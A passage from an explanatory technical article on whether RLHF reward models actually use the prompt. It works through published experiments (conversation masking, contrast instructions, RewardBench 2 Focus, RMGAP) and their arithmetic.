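| Third | −1 | 1.53 | −2.53 | 0.07 |

The last column averages one half, as the rule requires. The first response has a prompt-free lead of 1.53. The first two prompts add to this lead, but the third contributes −2.53, which reverses the order.

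The search needs only the existing reward model, which scores both responses under each prompt. The remaining steps are arithmetic on the differences between the two responses' scores.

### Why not just average the scores?

A more obvious way to remove the prompt's effect would be to average each response's score over all prompts and compare the averages. Mao and colleagues give an example where this is badly misleading. On 0.1% of prompts, the first response scores 1,000,000 and the second scores 0. On all other prompts, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The first response's average is 1,000 and the second's is 0.999, so the first looks far better even though the second wins on 99.9% of prompts.

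The one-half rule gives F ≈ −1 for the same numbers, so the second response has a modest prompt-free lead. Because the logistic function never goes above 1, a gap of a million affects F barely more than a gap of 10 does. In the three-prompt example above, changing the third gap from −1 to −100 would lower the plain average of the gaps from 1.33 to −31.67, but would lower F only from 1.53 to 1.34.

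Mao and colleagues also object that scores under different prompts have no common zero, so averaging them mixes quantities on different scales. This is a problem when the two responses' scores are averaged over different sets of prompts. But in their example both responses use the same prompts, so the arbitrary zeros cancel, and the problem comes entirely from a few enormous gaps between the responses' scores.

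The one-half rule also has a scale problem. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the rankings unchanged, but the three gaps would become 30, 20 and −10, and F would be 20. In the original units that is 2, the middle gap, rather than 1.53. Dividing every score by ten would instead bring F close to 1.33 in the original units, which is the plain average of the gaps. So F is somewhere between the average and the median, depending on how spread out the model's scores are. The attribute ratings behind QRM-Llama3-8B run from 0 to 1 and its weights sum to one, so its gaps should mostly be smaller than 1. For gaps that small, the rule gives nearly the same answer as a plain average.

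### When the two parts do not simply add

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their method's main limitation. A reward model might, for instance, multiply the two parts, so that suiting the prompt earns more points for a long response than for a short one. To see how much this matters, they built an artificial scorer with

score = fit to the prompt × (response length / average length)

The fit is 1.0 for the response that suits the prompt better and 0.1 for the other, or 0.5 for each if they suit it equally well. Some random noise is added to the fit, and the prompts and responses come from SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. The additive method was then run on these scores without adjustment.

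In an example without noise, the first response is twice the average length and the second is half the average length. The gap is 1.95 when the first suits the prompt better, 0.75 when they suit it equally and −0.30 when the second suits it better. With equal weights, F is about 0.79. The method correctly detects that the scorer favours the longer response, although 0.79 doesn't correspond to any quantity in the scorer's formula.

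With a scorer biased towards length, pairs in which the preferred response was shorter should have smaller prompt-free gaps than the others. Across the whole data set, most did, but some did not. Mao and colleagues consider this good enough for deciding which training pairs to use first, but they don't use the prompt-related part as a score in its own right because its values may be inaccurate. That caution seems right, since the artificial scorer had a single response feature and the check tested only whether the method could sort pairs by it, which is much easier than recovering the correct size of P for each prompt.

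The sum can fail in a second way, even for ordinary scores. Suppose response A leads B by 3, 2 and −1 under three prompts, and B leads C by −1, 2 and 3 under the same prompts. Then A leads C by 2, 4 and 2. The search gives a prompt-free gap of 1.53 between A and B, and the same between B and C. If each response had a prompt-free score r₂(y), the gap between A and C would be the sum of these, about 3.07, but the search gives 2.62. When the rule is applied to each pair separately, in general no response-only scorer could produce all the resulting gaps. This does no harm as long as each response appears in only one pair, which is common in preference data.

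### The weight on the original prompt

So far every prompt has counted equally. In the full version of the rule, a prompt's weight is proportional to how common it is times the probability that it would lead to these two responses. If developers generated the responses with a language model they can access, they can compute that probability from the model's predictions, token by token. For other data sets, Mao and colleagues use a shortcut. They take the original prompt and some random ones, give the original a fixed weight p, and divide the remaining weight equally among the random ones.

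The choice of p can change the answer completely. The table below reuses the gaps of 3, 2 and −1, and varies both p and which of the three prompts is the original.

| Weight p on the original prompt | F if the original prompt has the gap of 3 | F if the original prompt has the gap of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 2.68 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |

The reward model and its three gaps are the same throughout, but at p = 0.8, which response the prompt-free gap favours depends on which prompt was in the training record. At p = 1, the rule reduces to σ(gap − F) = ½ for the original prompt alone, so F equals the whole gap and P is zero. This is the pessimistic estimate mentioned earlier, and it would apply even to a reward model that used the prompt perfectly. The paper doesn't give the value of p in its description of the experimental settings.

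Using the exact weights doesn't help much. Suppose a response is 100 tokens long and each token is, on average, twice as likely under the original prompt as under another. The whole response is then 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely under the original, and the second response multiplies the imbalance again. Unless another prompt asks for nearly the same thing, the original gets practically all the weight, which is effectively the p = 1 case again.

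A smaller fixed p avoids that result by giving weight to random prompts, most of which neither response could answer. The split would be far more informative if both responses might plausibly answer the other prompts, as with the exam question and the one-sentence question about vaccines. Random draws from a large data set will rarely include such prompts.

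## Hiding most of the conversation from a reward model

Random prompts rarely make sense with the responses they are paired with. A gentler test keeps each response with its own conversation but deletes most of that conversation. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between assistant replies. They cut more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and counted how often the model still gave the preferred reply the higher score.

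| Share of the conversation removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 10% of the conversation left, the model keeps 84% of its advantage over guessing, and with 3% left it keeps 54%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and often relies mainly on the response.

### The last tenth often contains the question

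This procedure removes the user's latest message last, because that message comes at the end of the conversation. One of the paper's examples is a chat of about 99 words that ends with the ten-word question "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?" Removing 90% of this conversation would leave the whole question, and removing 97% would leave "a plant-based diet?", which still reveals the topic.

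The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Removing the first 90% of the conversation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6, about 24 times as much per token. A response-only scorer would have the same accuracy however much we removed, so this model clearly uses the end of the prompt.

Dou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which parts of the longer HH-RLHF conversations mattered for judging the replies. The relevant parts were mostly near the end. They suspect that this pattern teaches the reward model to neglect the rest of the conversation, which is plausible. But it also means that a perfect judge could get most of these comparisons right without seeing most of the conversation.

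Preferences on individual pairs could also have changed more than the averages show. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points when half the conversation was hidden, but that could happen if 5% of pairs went from right to wrong and 4.9% went from wrong to right.

In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) also masked HH-RLHF examples from the front, treating prompt and response as one text. Accuracy held steady until about 80% of the text was gone, then dropped sharply. Zang attributes this to the one-directional design of these networks, in which a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score comes from the final token, which can draw on everything before it.

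Newer reward models do change their scores when earlier messages are removed. *Poolwise* describes a test of 17 models on 163 conversations with several turns, in which the models saw only the last user message and the response. The average change in a response's score ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across models. For three of these models, removing the earlier turns moved scores by 0.57 to 0.78 standard deviations, while rewording the prompt moved them by only 0.14 to 0.23. These are shifts in the scores of single responses, so they could partly cancel when we compare two responses.

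### How far a response can be judged on its own

The reply in the diet example recommends fruits, nuts, whole grains and a visit to a nutritionist, so anyone could guess roughly what the user had asked. An insult or an answer that contradicts itself is usually a bad reply whatever the question was. A person who saw only the two replies would probably also pick the better one more than half the time. Dou and colleagues don't report how well people do when they see only the replies, or how well a model trained on replies alone would do, so it is hard to say whether 61.8% is surprisingly high.

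In the mathematics study by Xu and colleagues, which trained reward models with a cross-entropy loss rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, removing the question barely lowered accuracy. But even with the question, the reward model raised accuracy only about two points above the 64.4% reached without selection.

Selection could improve accuracy more when a weaker language model wrote the solutions. Each column of the table gives average accuracy over the same four benchmarks for a different reward model.

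| What the reward model saw besides the solutions | Stronger writer, best of 16 | Weaker writer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| The correct question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| A question from another problem | 65.4% | 24.0% |

For the weaker writer, removing the question reduced the 10.4-point gain from selection by 3.0 points. Supplying the wrong question eliminated the gain. So even a reward model that works fairly well without the prompt can depend heavily on it when it is present.

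In a harsher version of the test, *Poolwise* replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. For three models trained on pairwise preferences, it measured how strongly scores followed human ratings among responses to the same prompt. With the original prompts, a response rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.39 standard deviations higher. Under the generic instruction, the figure ranged from −0.13 to 0.15. Without the real prompt, these models' rankings mostly stopped following human judgement, in contrast to the HH-RLHF results. However, a generic instruction may act more like a wrong prompt than a missing one, and it is an unusual input for a reward model.

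Researchers had already debated this kind of reasoning in work on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models trained on the hypothesis alone do well on some standard data sets, which led people to suspect that models trained on both ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on the full input, which reached 91%.

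They then edited the context in 600 examples from this task and a related one so that the correct label changed, leaving the other sentence alone. They chose examples that a simpler model had got right, either from the partial input or from word patterns, because those were the most likely to contain a shortcut. The full model gave the new correct label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% of the time for the eighth, so it mostly didn't rely on the hypothesis even though it could have. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks, finds that some models trained on the full input do still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data.

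Hiding the prompt shows how much of a test set a model can get right without it. We have to change the prompt to find out whether the model changes its answer when the prompt requires it.

### Editing what the user wants

Dou and colleagues tried this by hand on a few conversations. In the diet example, the user plans to switch to a plant-based diet and asks for tips. The reply suggests meal prepping, new recipes and a balance of whole foods, and it scores 3.06. In the edited conversation, the user is switching for ethical and environmental reasons and ends by asking for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same reply mostly doesn't answer that question, but it still scores 2.91. The score also barely changes in the paper's opening illustration, from 2.87 before the edit to 2.95 after it.

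These examples compare scores across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary. Suppose a second reply about composting and train travel scored 1.0 in the original conversation and 4.0 in the edited one. The meal-prepping reply would win the first comparison and lose the second, as it should, even though its score had barely moved. Dou and colleagues don't score a second reply, so their example doesn't show whether the model missed a reversal.

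Another example suggests that the model is more sensitive to some parts of a conversation than others. A user who needs a laptop for work and browsing gets a list of three gaming laptops. This reply scores 1.52 when the last message asks for laptops suited to "everyday office work" and 2.36 when it asks only for "a few more laptops", although the user's needs are still stated a few messages earlier. If we take the scores at face value, the model responded to the last message and gave too little weight to the earlier one.

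The paper's strongest evidence is in an appendix and avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. Dou and colleagues tested the same kind of HH-RLHF reward model on RPR, a data set in which two scenarios call for opposite rankings of the same two responses. The model missed the reversal in 81% of cases, keeping the same ranking when the scenario changed.

A response-only scorer would have missed every reversal, so the prompt had some effect in the remaining 19% of cases. That is still a poor result, because ranking the responses at random each time would get both scenarios right in 25% of cases. Some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar prompt format, since the model had trained on ordinary conversations. Even so, we learn more about missed reversals from this one test than from the whole masking curve.

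### What attention weights can and can't tell us

Dou and colleagues trace the neglect to attention, the mechanism that updates each token's vector using other tokens. In every layer, a token assigns weights to itself and the tokens before it. The weights add up to one and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the update. The paper reports the weights from the final token, whose vector produces the score.

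The conversation received between 5% and 22% of the weight, depending on the layers, and the response received between 6% and 20%. Most of the rest went to two special marker tokens, one at the start of the text and one between the conversation and the response. In five of the seven groups of layers, the conversation received more total weight than the response. The conversation is often longer, so each of its words may well have received less weight, but these figures give little evidence that the model uses only the response.

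The marker between the conversation and the response makes the weights even harder to interpret. It received 27% to 40% of the weight, and it can draw on the entire conversation but none of the response, so its vector could contain a summary of what the user wants. The response's tokens can also draw on the conversation, so their vectors may contain information from it. A low weight on the user's words therefore doesn't mean that those words had little effect on the score. Editing the words gives better evidence because it shows how they affect the score, whichever vectors carry the information.

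The paper also claims that the model attends more to the conversation when it ranks a pair correctly than when it ranks one incorrectly. But the plotted weights add up to about one in both cases, so they show only how attention is spread within the conversation, not how much the conversation receives in total. In most layers, the last tenth of the conversation got a somewhat larger share when the model was wrong. The model may have missed something earlier in the conversation, but this is only a correlation.

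### Training the model to look back

The proposed remedy, AttnRM, adds a reward for attention to the relevant parts of a conversation. Dou and colleagues first split each conversation of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments. For each segment, a language model reads the full conversation, both responses and the segment, then answers yes or no to whether the segment matters for judging the responses. The tokens in the "yes" segments count as relevant.

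Training then uses the loss

loss = −log σ(gap) − β × strength + γ × unevenness

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Strength is the average attention from the final token to the relevant tokens, and unevenness is how much that attention varies across those tokens. Both are averaged over the chosen and rejected responses. The unevenness term keeps the model from meeting the target by attending to only a few words. The main experiments use β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

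Dou and colleagues tuned two otherwise similar language models, one with AttnRM and the other with a standard reward model. They then used GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts for each task.

| Task | AttnRM wins | Ties | AttnRM losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpful replies | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

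Excluding ties, AttnRM won 64%, 63% and 68% of the comparisons. The first two figures are each based on about 60 decisions, so their margin of error is around 12 points. Summaries showed the clearest gain, as we might expect, since a summary has to match the post to be useful. The reward model itself improved less, with average accuracy on four sets of comparisons from other sources rising from 58.8% to 60.7%.

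Marking the relevant segments seems to help. Excluding ties, the win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 63.8% with GPT-4o's markings and 57.5% when training instead encouraged attention to the whole conversation.

It is less clear whether AttnRM fixes missed reversals. Attention to the conversation rose from 11–19% to 25–41% on a separate benchmark, but the loss is designed to increase it. In the edited diet example, the reply's score fell from 2.89 to 1.57, a far bigger drop than with the standard model, though this is again one response under two prompts. The paper doesn't report AttnRM's results on the masking test or on the RPR reversals, and the second would have been the obvious check. A reversal depends on the prompt affecting the two responses differently, and the added terms don't require the extra attention to do this.

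*DARM*, a follow-up by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), attributes more of the problem to the data. They find that comparisons whose outcome depends only weakly on the conversation encourage a reward model to ignore it. They add a training term that increases how much information the conversation gives about the score once the response is known. This term targets the score directly instead of the attention weights, and they report better accuracy on both familiar data and new sources. In principle, though, a model could also satisfy the term by raising or lowering both responses' scores together whenever the conversation changes, which would leave their order unchanged.

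## Similar questions with different correct answers

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, an early test for missed reversals. Each automatically assembled set contains two prompts that look alike but have different answers.

One set comes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The first question is about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe inks, and the second is about the primaries in additive models, which describe light. "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" should score higher for the first question, and "red, green, and blue" for the second. Both answers are short and fluent, so a reward model has to use the question to choose between them.

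Shen and colleagues started from four data sets in which people had ranked responses, and kept the preferred response to each prompt. They then used a sentence-embedding model to turn the prompts into vectors, and paired prompts whose cosine similarity was between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Prompts below that range would have little in common, and prompts above it might mean the same thing.

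The method needs no new labels, but some of its reversals are weak. In one set, the task is to paraphrase two Twitter posts that both report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in the draft, so either paraphrase would almost work for either post. Other sets have much clearer reversals. One pairs a news story about a woman who lost her home in a storm with another about a couple who had nearly given up hope of having a child, and a summary of either story is plainly a bad summary of the other.

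### What a response-only scorer would get

Call the two prompts x and x′, and their correct responses y and y′. The first measure, response consistency, is the share of sets in which

r(x, y) > r(x, y′)

A response-only scorer ranks the responses in the same order under both prompts, so it ranks them correctly for exactly one of the two colour questions. Its accuracy is therefore 50% when we test every set under both prompts. The published formula uses only one prompt per set, but the average is still 50% if the choice of prompt is independent of the scores.

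The reverse doesn't hold, because a reward model can score close to 50% without ignoring the prompt. Let f be the share of sets that it ranks correctly under both prompts and g the share that it ranks wrongly under both. In the remaining sets it keeps the same order, which is a missed reversal. Its response consistency is then

½ + (f − g) / 2

A result of 53.6% means only that f exceeds g by 7.2 percentage points. The model might rank 7.2% of sets correctly under both prompts and keep the same order in the other 92.8%. Or it might change its order quite often, but in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one. To find out which, we would have to count the unchanged orders, as Dou and colleagues did with RPR.

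### Close to chance on all four tasks

For every data set except StackExchange, Shen and colleagues trained a separate reward model from LLaMA-7B with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. For StackExchange, they used an existing public model. The table compares response consistency with accuracy on ordinary test pairs, where both responses were written for the same prompt.

| Data set | Task | Ordinary test pairs | Response consistency | People's response consistency |
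|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Answering questions | 67.3% | 50.1% | 81.0% |
| WMT | Translation | 78.0% | 56.4% | 89.0% |
| Twitter | Paraphrasing | 85.0% | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| RealSumm | Summarising news | 72.1% | 47.7% | 78.0% |
| Average | | 75.6% | 53.6% | 82.8% |

The human figures come from the majority vote of three annotators on 100 randomly chosen items. All three were authors on the paper and knew how the test worked, which may have helped them. The margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain a gap of 29 points. Training one reward model on all four tasks together didn't help either, and it averaged 53.0%.

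Ordinary preference data probably explains a good part of this. Both responses in a training pair usually address the prompt, so raters choose between them on other qualities, and training does little to teach the model whether a response belongs to its prompt. This would account for the RealSumm result, where the model did slightly worse than chance even though the wrong summary could describe a completely different story.

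Contrast Instructions therefore tests a skill that the reward model had little chance to learn from its training data. The skill still matters in practice, because a chatbot that misreads "subtractive" will write a fluent answer about red, green and blue, and the reward model should give that answer a low score.

### Comparing one response under two questions

The second measure, instruction consistency, keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. It is the share of sets in which

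r(x, y) > r(x′, y)

So "cyan, magenta, and yellow" should score higher as an answer to the subtractive question than to the additive one. The reward models averaged 49.4%, with results from 48.2% to 52.6% across the four data sets. People averaged 81.7%.

This looks just as bad as the first result, but much less follows from it, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

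| Question | "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" | "Red, green, and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive | 2 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 2 |
| Additive, with 5 added to both scores | 5 | 7 |

With the first two rows, the model passes every comparison on both measures. If we replace the second row with the third, the correct answer still scores higher under each question, so response consistency stays at 100%. But "cyan, magenta, and yellow" now scores 5 under the wrong question and 2 under the right one, so instruction consistency falls to 50%.

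It can't fall any lower for a model that always picks the right response. Rearranging the four scores gives

[ r(x, y) − r(x′, y) ] + [ r(x′, y′) − r(x, y′) ] = [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] + [ r(x′, y′) − r(x′, y) ]

The left side is the sum of the margins for the two instruction comparisons, and the right side is the sum for the two response comparisons. If both response margins are positive, at least one instruction margin must be positive too. A reward model with perfect response consistency can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 100% on instruction consistency, depending on shifts that the loss doesn't constrain.

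Those shifts do not change the sum itself, so its sign would be a fairer test of whether the prompt moves the reward gap in the right direction. A positive sum would still not guarantee that the preference reverses. In the recipe example, the sum is 1.2, but the noodles get the higher reward under both prompts.

Shen and colleagues expected lower scores on this measure because the loss ranks responses rather than prompts. They still count a low score as a failure of the reward model. That is reasonable if the goal is to filter a data set by comparing scores across prompts, but a low score isn't a failure at the task the model was trained for.

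Prompt-only shifts can also make a reward model look better than it is. *Poolwise* reports a similar test that scored each response under its own prompt and under three related prompts that asked for something else. For two of the seven reward models, the original prompt gave the highest score at least 94% of the time. But when the response was replaced with a stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help."), the original prompt still gave the highest score 43% of the time for one of these models and 47% for the other, compared with 25% expected by chance. The stock reply suits all four prompts equally well, so part of the two models' success did not come from matching responses to prompts.

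### Two remedies and a chatbot

Shen and colleagues propose two ways to improve consistency without a longer training run. The first, ConvexDA, changes the training data. It makes five variants of each preference pair by replacing words in the responses with synonyms. It then embeds the variants, reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and picks one at a corner of the resulting cloud of points. This variant replaces the original pair, so the data set stays the same size.

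RewardFusion changes the scoring instead. For each new prompt and response, it averages the new score with the scores of training examples whose cosine similarity to the new pair is above 0.95, giving more weight to closer matches.

| Reward model | Ordinary test pairs | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| ConvexDA | 75.8% | 56.5% | 53.7% |
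| RewardFusion | 75.7% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 75.9% | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| Extra training on contrast sets | 76.6% | 64.2% | 62.9% |

Together, the two methods add 3.7 points to response consistency and 4.7 to instruction consistency, which leaves most of the gap with human performance. The small gains are unsurprising. ConvexDA may stop the model from relying on particular words, but it keeps the prompt and the label the same, so the model is still never trained on a pair of responses whose order depends on the prompt. RewardFusion averages over similar examples, which should reduce noise but could also blur the difference between two similar questions.

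The last row comes from reward models that also trained on sets built like the test, but from the training data. Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the models had already trained on the format, but the result is still informative. The extra training raised response consistency by 10.6 points, nearly three times as much as the other two methods combined. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose by only one point, so a developer looking only at that figure would hardly have noticed the improvement.

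They then trained two chatbots on StackExchange data, one with the standard reward model and one with a more consistent one. GPT-4 graded their answers to MT-Bench, a set of difficult questions, from 1 to 10. The second chatbot scored 3.89 on single questions, against 3.44 for the first, and 3.18 on longer conversations, against 2.39. Human raters also found its answers to StackExchange questions more useful, rating them 57.8% on average against 50.9%. Factual accuracy was about the same for both, at 50.0% and 49.1%.

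Relevance hardly differed either, at 92.2% for the second chatbot and 92.4% for the first. A reward model that could barely match answers to questions still produced a chatbot that stayed on topic. The language model had already learned to stay on topic before reinforcement learning, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point would have helped to preserve that behaviour.

The improvement in usefulness is encouraging, but the experiment compares only two chatbots, and the paper is inconsistent about how they differ. According to the main text, the better reward model was trained on contrast sets, but according to an appendix, it used ConvexDA. We therefore can't tell which method improved usefulness.

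### Wrong answers that suit a neighbouring question

These scores describe reward models built on a small language model from early 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Newer evidence comes from related test items in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced such items in a benchmark called LLMBar. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The correct response is just "96". The rejected response explains the general formula, which answers a similar instruction from the same data set. The researchers usually took the correct response from a weaker writer and the rejected one from a stronger writer, so that the wrong answer would look better.

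Two early reward models chose the correct response in 17.9% and 38.1% of the 134 items of this kind, where guessing would give 50%. In Contrast Instructions, a scorer that ignores the prompt gets 50% because each response is correct once and incorrect once. In these 134 items, each pair appears under only one instruction, and a scorer that favours polished answers will do worse than chance.

Zeng and colleagues also deliberately chose unusually hard items. They dropped a candidate item if most of eight judgements by ChatGPT-based evaluators were correct, then checked the rest by hand. The reward model with the lower score had learned from language models' judgements, so it may have picked up some of the same weaknesses. The other had learned from human judgements. Neither score is an estimate of how often a reward model would make this mistake in normal use.

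Later reward models do far better on a successor to these items, the Focus category of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 495 prompts from real users. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected responses. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the three rejected responses discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. The reward model must score the correct response highest of the four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

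Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reached 98.4%, and several other reward models of about the same size scored above 95%. General-purpose language models acting as judges did worse, with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It's hard to see how a response-only scorer could come close to 98%, unless the rejected responses share some flaw that gives them away. (The benchmark's creators checked the method by hand but not every item.)

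So a modern reward model can usually detect when a response answers the wrong question. However, Focus pairs each set of responses with only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often preferences reverse when the prompt changes. A model that handles a change of topic may also still fail on a change of style, which *RMGAP* (2026) examines.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The table gives the Focus accuracy of the best model they found for each combination of starting model and dataset.

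| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 63.2% | not reported | 77.8% |

All of these models used the same loss, yet changing only the training data changed accuracy by 22 points for the first starting model. The Skywork collection is the smaller of the two, with about 80,000 comparisons against 270,000. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on Tulu data had the lowest score in the table, so a larger network didn't make up for the difference in data.

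## The same four responses ranked under twelve prompts

*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model changes its ranking of responses when users want the same information in different styles. Each of its 1,097 items pairs four responses to one request with four prompts, each of which makes a different response the right choice. Every prompt has two paraphrases, so a reward model ranks the same four responses twelve times. The top response should change from one prompt to the next but stay the same across paraphrases, so one item can reveal both missed and unwarranted reversals.

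### Armed robbery for a lawyer and for teenagers

One item is about the meaning of "armed robbery". Language models wrote four responses in different styles, and a language model that had seen all four then wrote a prompt to suit each one.

| What the user wants | Response that suits it |
|---|---|
| A precise, objective definition for documents in a criminal case | Two formal sentences of definition |
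| A conversational explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop | A long, chatty explanation with a bank hold-up as its example |
| Just the basics, without legal jargon | Three informal sentences |
| A detailed legal analysis | A long, formal paragraph on the elements of the crime and its penalties |

All four responses describe the crime in much the same way, so none is simply wrong. The formal definition should rank above the workshop talk for the lawyer and below it for the teenagers.

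The style profiles cover formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each with five levels. Any two profiles in an item differ by at least eight steps in total. The items cover general chat, creative writing, mathematics and code, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For mathematics and code, automatic checks confirmed that the answers were correct, so their ranking depends on style.

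Response length varies with style, from an average of 528 tokens for the most terse responses to 1,117 for the most verbose. A reward model that generally favours long answers will therefore do poorly on prompts that call for short ones.

### What a response-only scorer would get

A response-only scorer ranks the four responses in the same order under all twelve prompts, so the benchmark's design determines its result on each of the three measures.

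*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the right response for a prompt ranks above one of the other three. Each pair of responses appears under two prompts that require opposite orders, so ranking the responses in the same order for every prompt gets 50%, as it did with the similar questions.

*Best-of-four accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the right response is ranked first. A fixed ranking puts the same response first for every prompt, and that response is right for one prompt in four, so the accuracy is 25%.

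*Consistency* is the share of paraphrase groups in which all three wordings produce the same complete ranking. A scorer that doesn't use the prompt produces the same ranking for every wording, so its consistency is 100%.

Random rankings would also average 50% and 25%, but they would rarely agree with each other. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so three random rankings would all match in only one of 24 × 24 = 576 groups on average, or 0.2% of the time. Consistency therefore distinguishes a model that ignores the prompt from one whose rankings are mostly noise.

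### The best scalar model

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the benchmark's eight scalar reward models, the standard kind that outputs a single number. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* confirms that the Skywork model was trained with the Bradley-Terry objective.

| Measure | Response-only scorer | Random ranking | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
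| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 50% | 69.97% |
| Best-of-four accuracy | 25% | 25% | 49.16% |
| Consistency | 100% | 0.2% | 57.95% |

The model uses the prompt. It picks the right response almost twice as often as it would if it scored responses without the prompt, but it picks the wrong one for more than half of the prompts.

Pairwise accuracy also limits how well the model can handle reversals. Here f is again the share of pairs the model ranks correctly under both prompts, and g is the share it ranks wrongly under both. An accuracy of 70% means that f exceeds g by about 40 percentage points, so f can't exceed 70%, and the model ranks at least 30% of pairs wrongly under one or both prompts.

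The published averages don't show how many of these failures are missed reversals. The model could have missed none only if it ranked 30% of pairs backwards under both prompts, choosing the workshop talk for the lawyer and the bare definition for the teenagers. That is hard to believe of a model that otherwise follows the prompt fairly well. If it ranked 5% of pairs backwards under both prompts, it would rank 45% correctly under both and miss the reversal in the other 50%.

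The errors also tend to occur together. If the three comparisons for a prompt were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would get all three right about 34% of the time. It actually does so 49% of the time, so it seems to do well on some prompts and get several comparisons wrong on others.

The Llama version of this reward model picks the right response only 46.6% of the time here, compared with 98.4% on the Focus test of answers to the wrong question, although both tests offer four candidates. A response about the wrong topic probably loses so much reward that its other qualities can't make up for it. When only the style is wrong, the prompt-related gap may be too small to overcome the prompt-free gap, although it is also less certain which response is correct.

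Pairwise accuracy for the Qwen version was about 73% on chat and on the harmless requests that sound dangerous, 68% on creative writing, and 66% on mathematics and code. *RMGAP* suggests that derivations and programs can vary less in style, which would make the right response harder to identify.

### How many reversals a changed ranking contains

A consistency of 57.95% means the ranking changed in 42% of paraphrase groups. The measure is strict. If the third- and fourth-ranked responses swap places under one of the three wordings, the whole group counts as inconsistent, even though best-of-n would return the same answer.

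Four responses form six pairs, and any change in their ranking reverses at least one pair. So at least 42/6, or 7%, of pairs changed order between at least two of the three wordings. If each pair had the same chance of changing and the changes were independent, the share would be about 9%. The true share could be higher, because one changed ranking may reverse several pairs.

The prompts also don't specify the order of the three unsuitable responses. A judge that always put the right response first and shuffled the other three would score 100% on both accuracy measures. But all three of its rankings in a group would match only once in 36, for a consistency of 2.8%. Some of the reward model's inconsistency may also involve pairs that have no correct order.

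### Scalar, DPO and generative models

*RMGAP* reports results for 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The table shows a selection of these and averages the results for the two DPO models.

| Model and scoring method | Bradley-Terry score? | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | Yes | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, scalar | Yes | 62.7% | 39.3% | 60.4% |
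| Two DPO models, log ratio | Yes, implied | 54.9% | 30.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yes-or-no verifier | No | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, mark from 1 to 10 | No | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranked list | No | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranked list | No | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |

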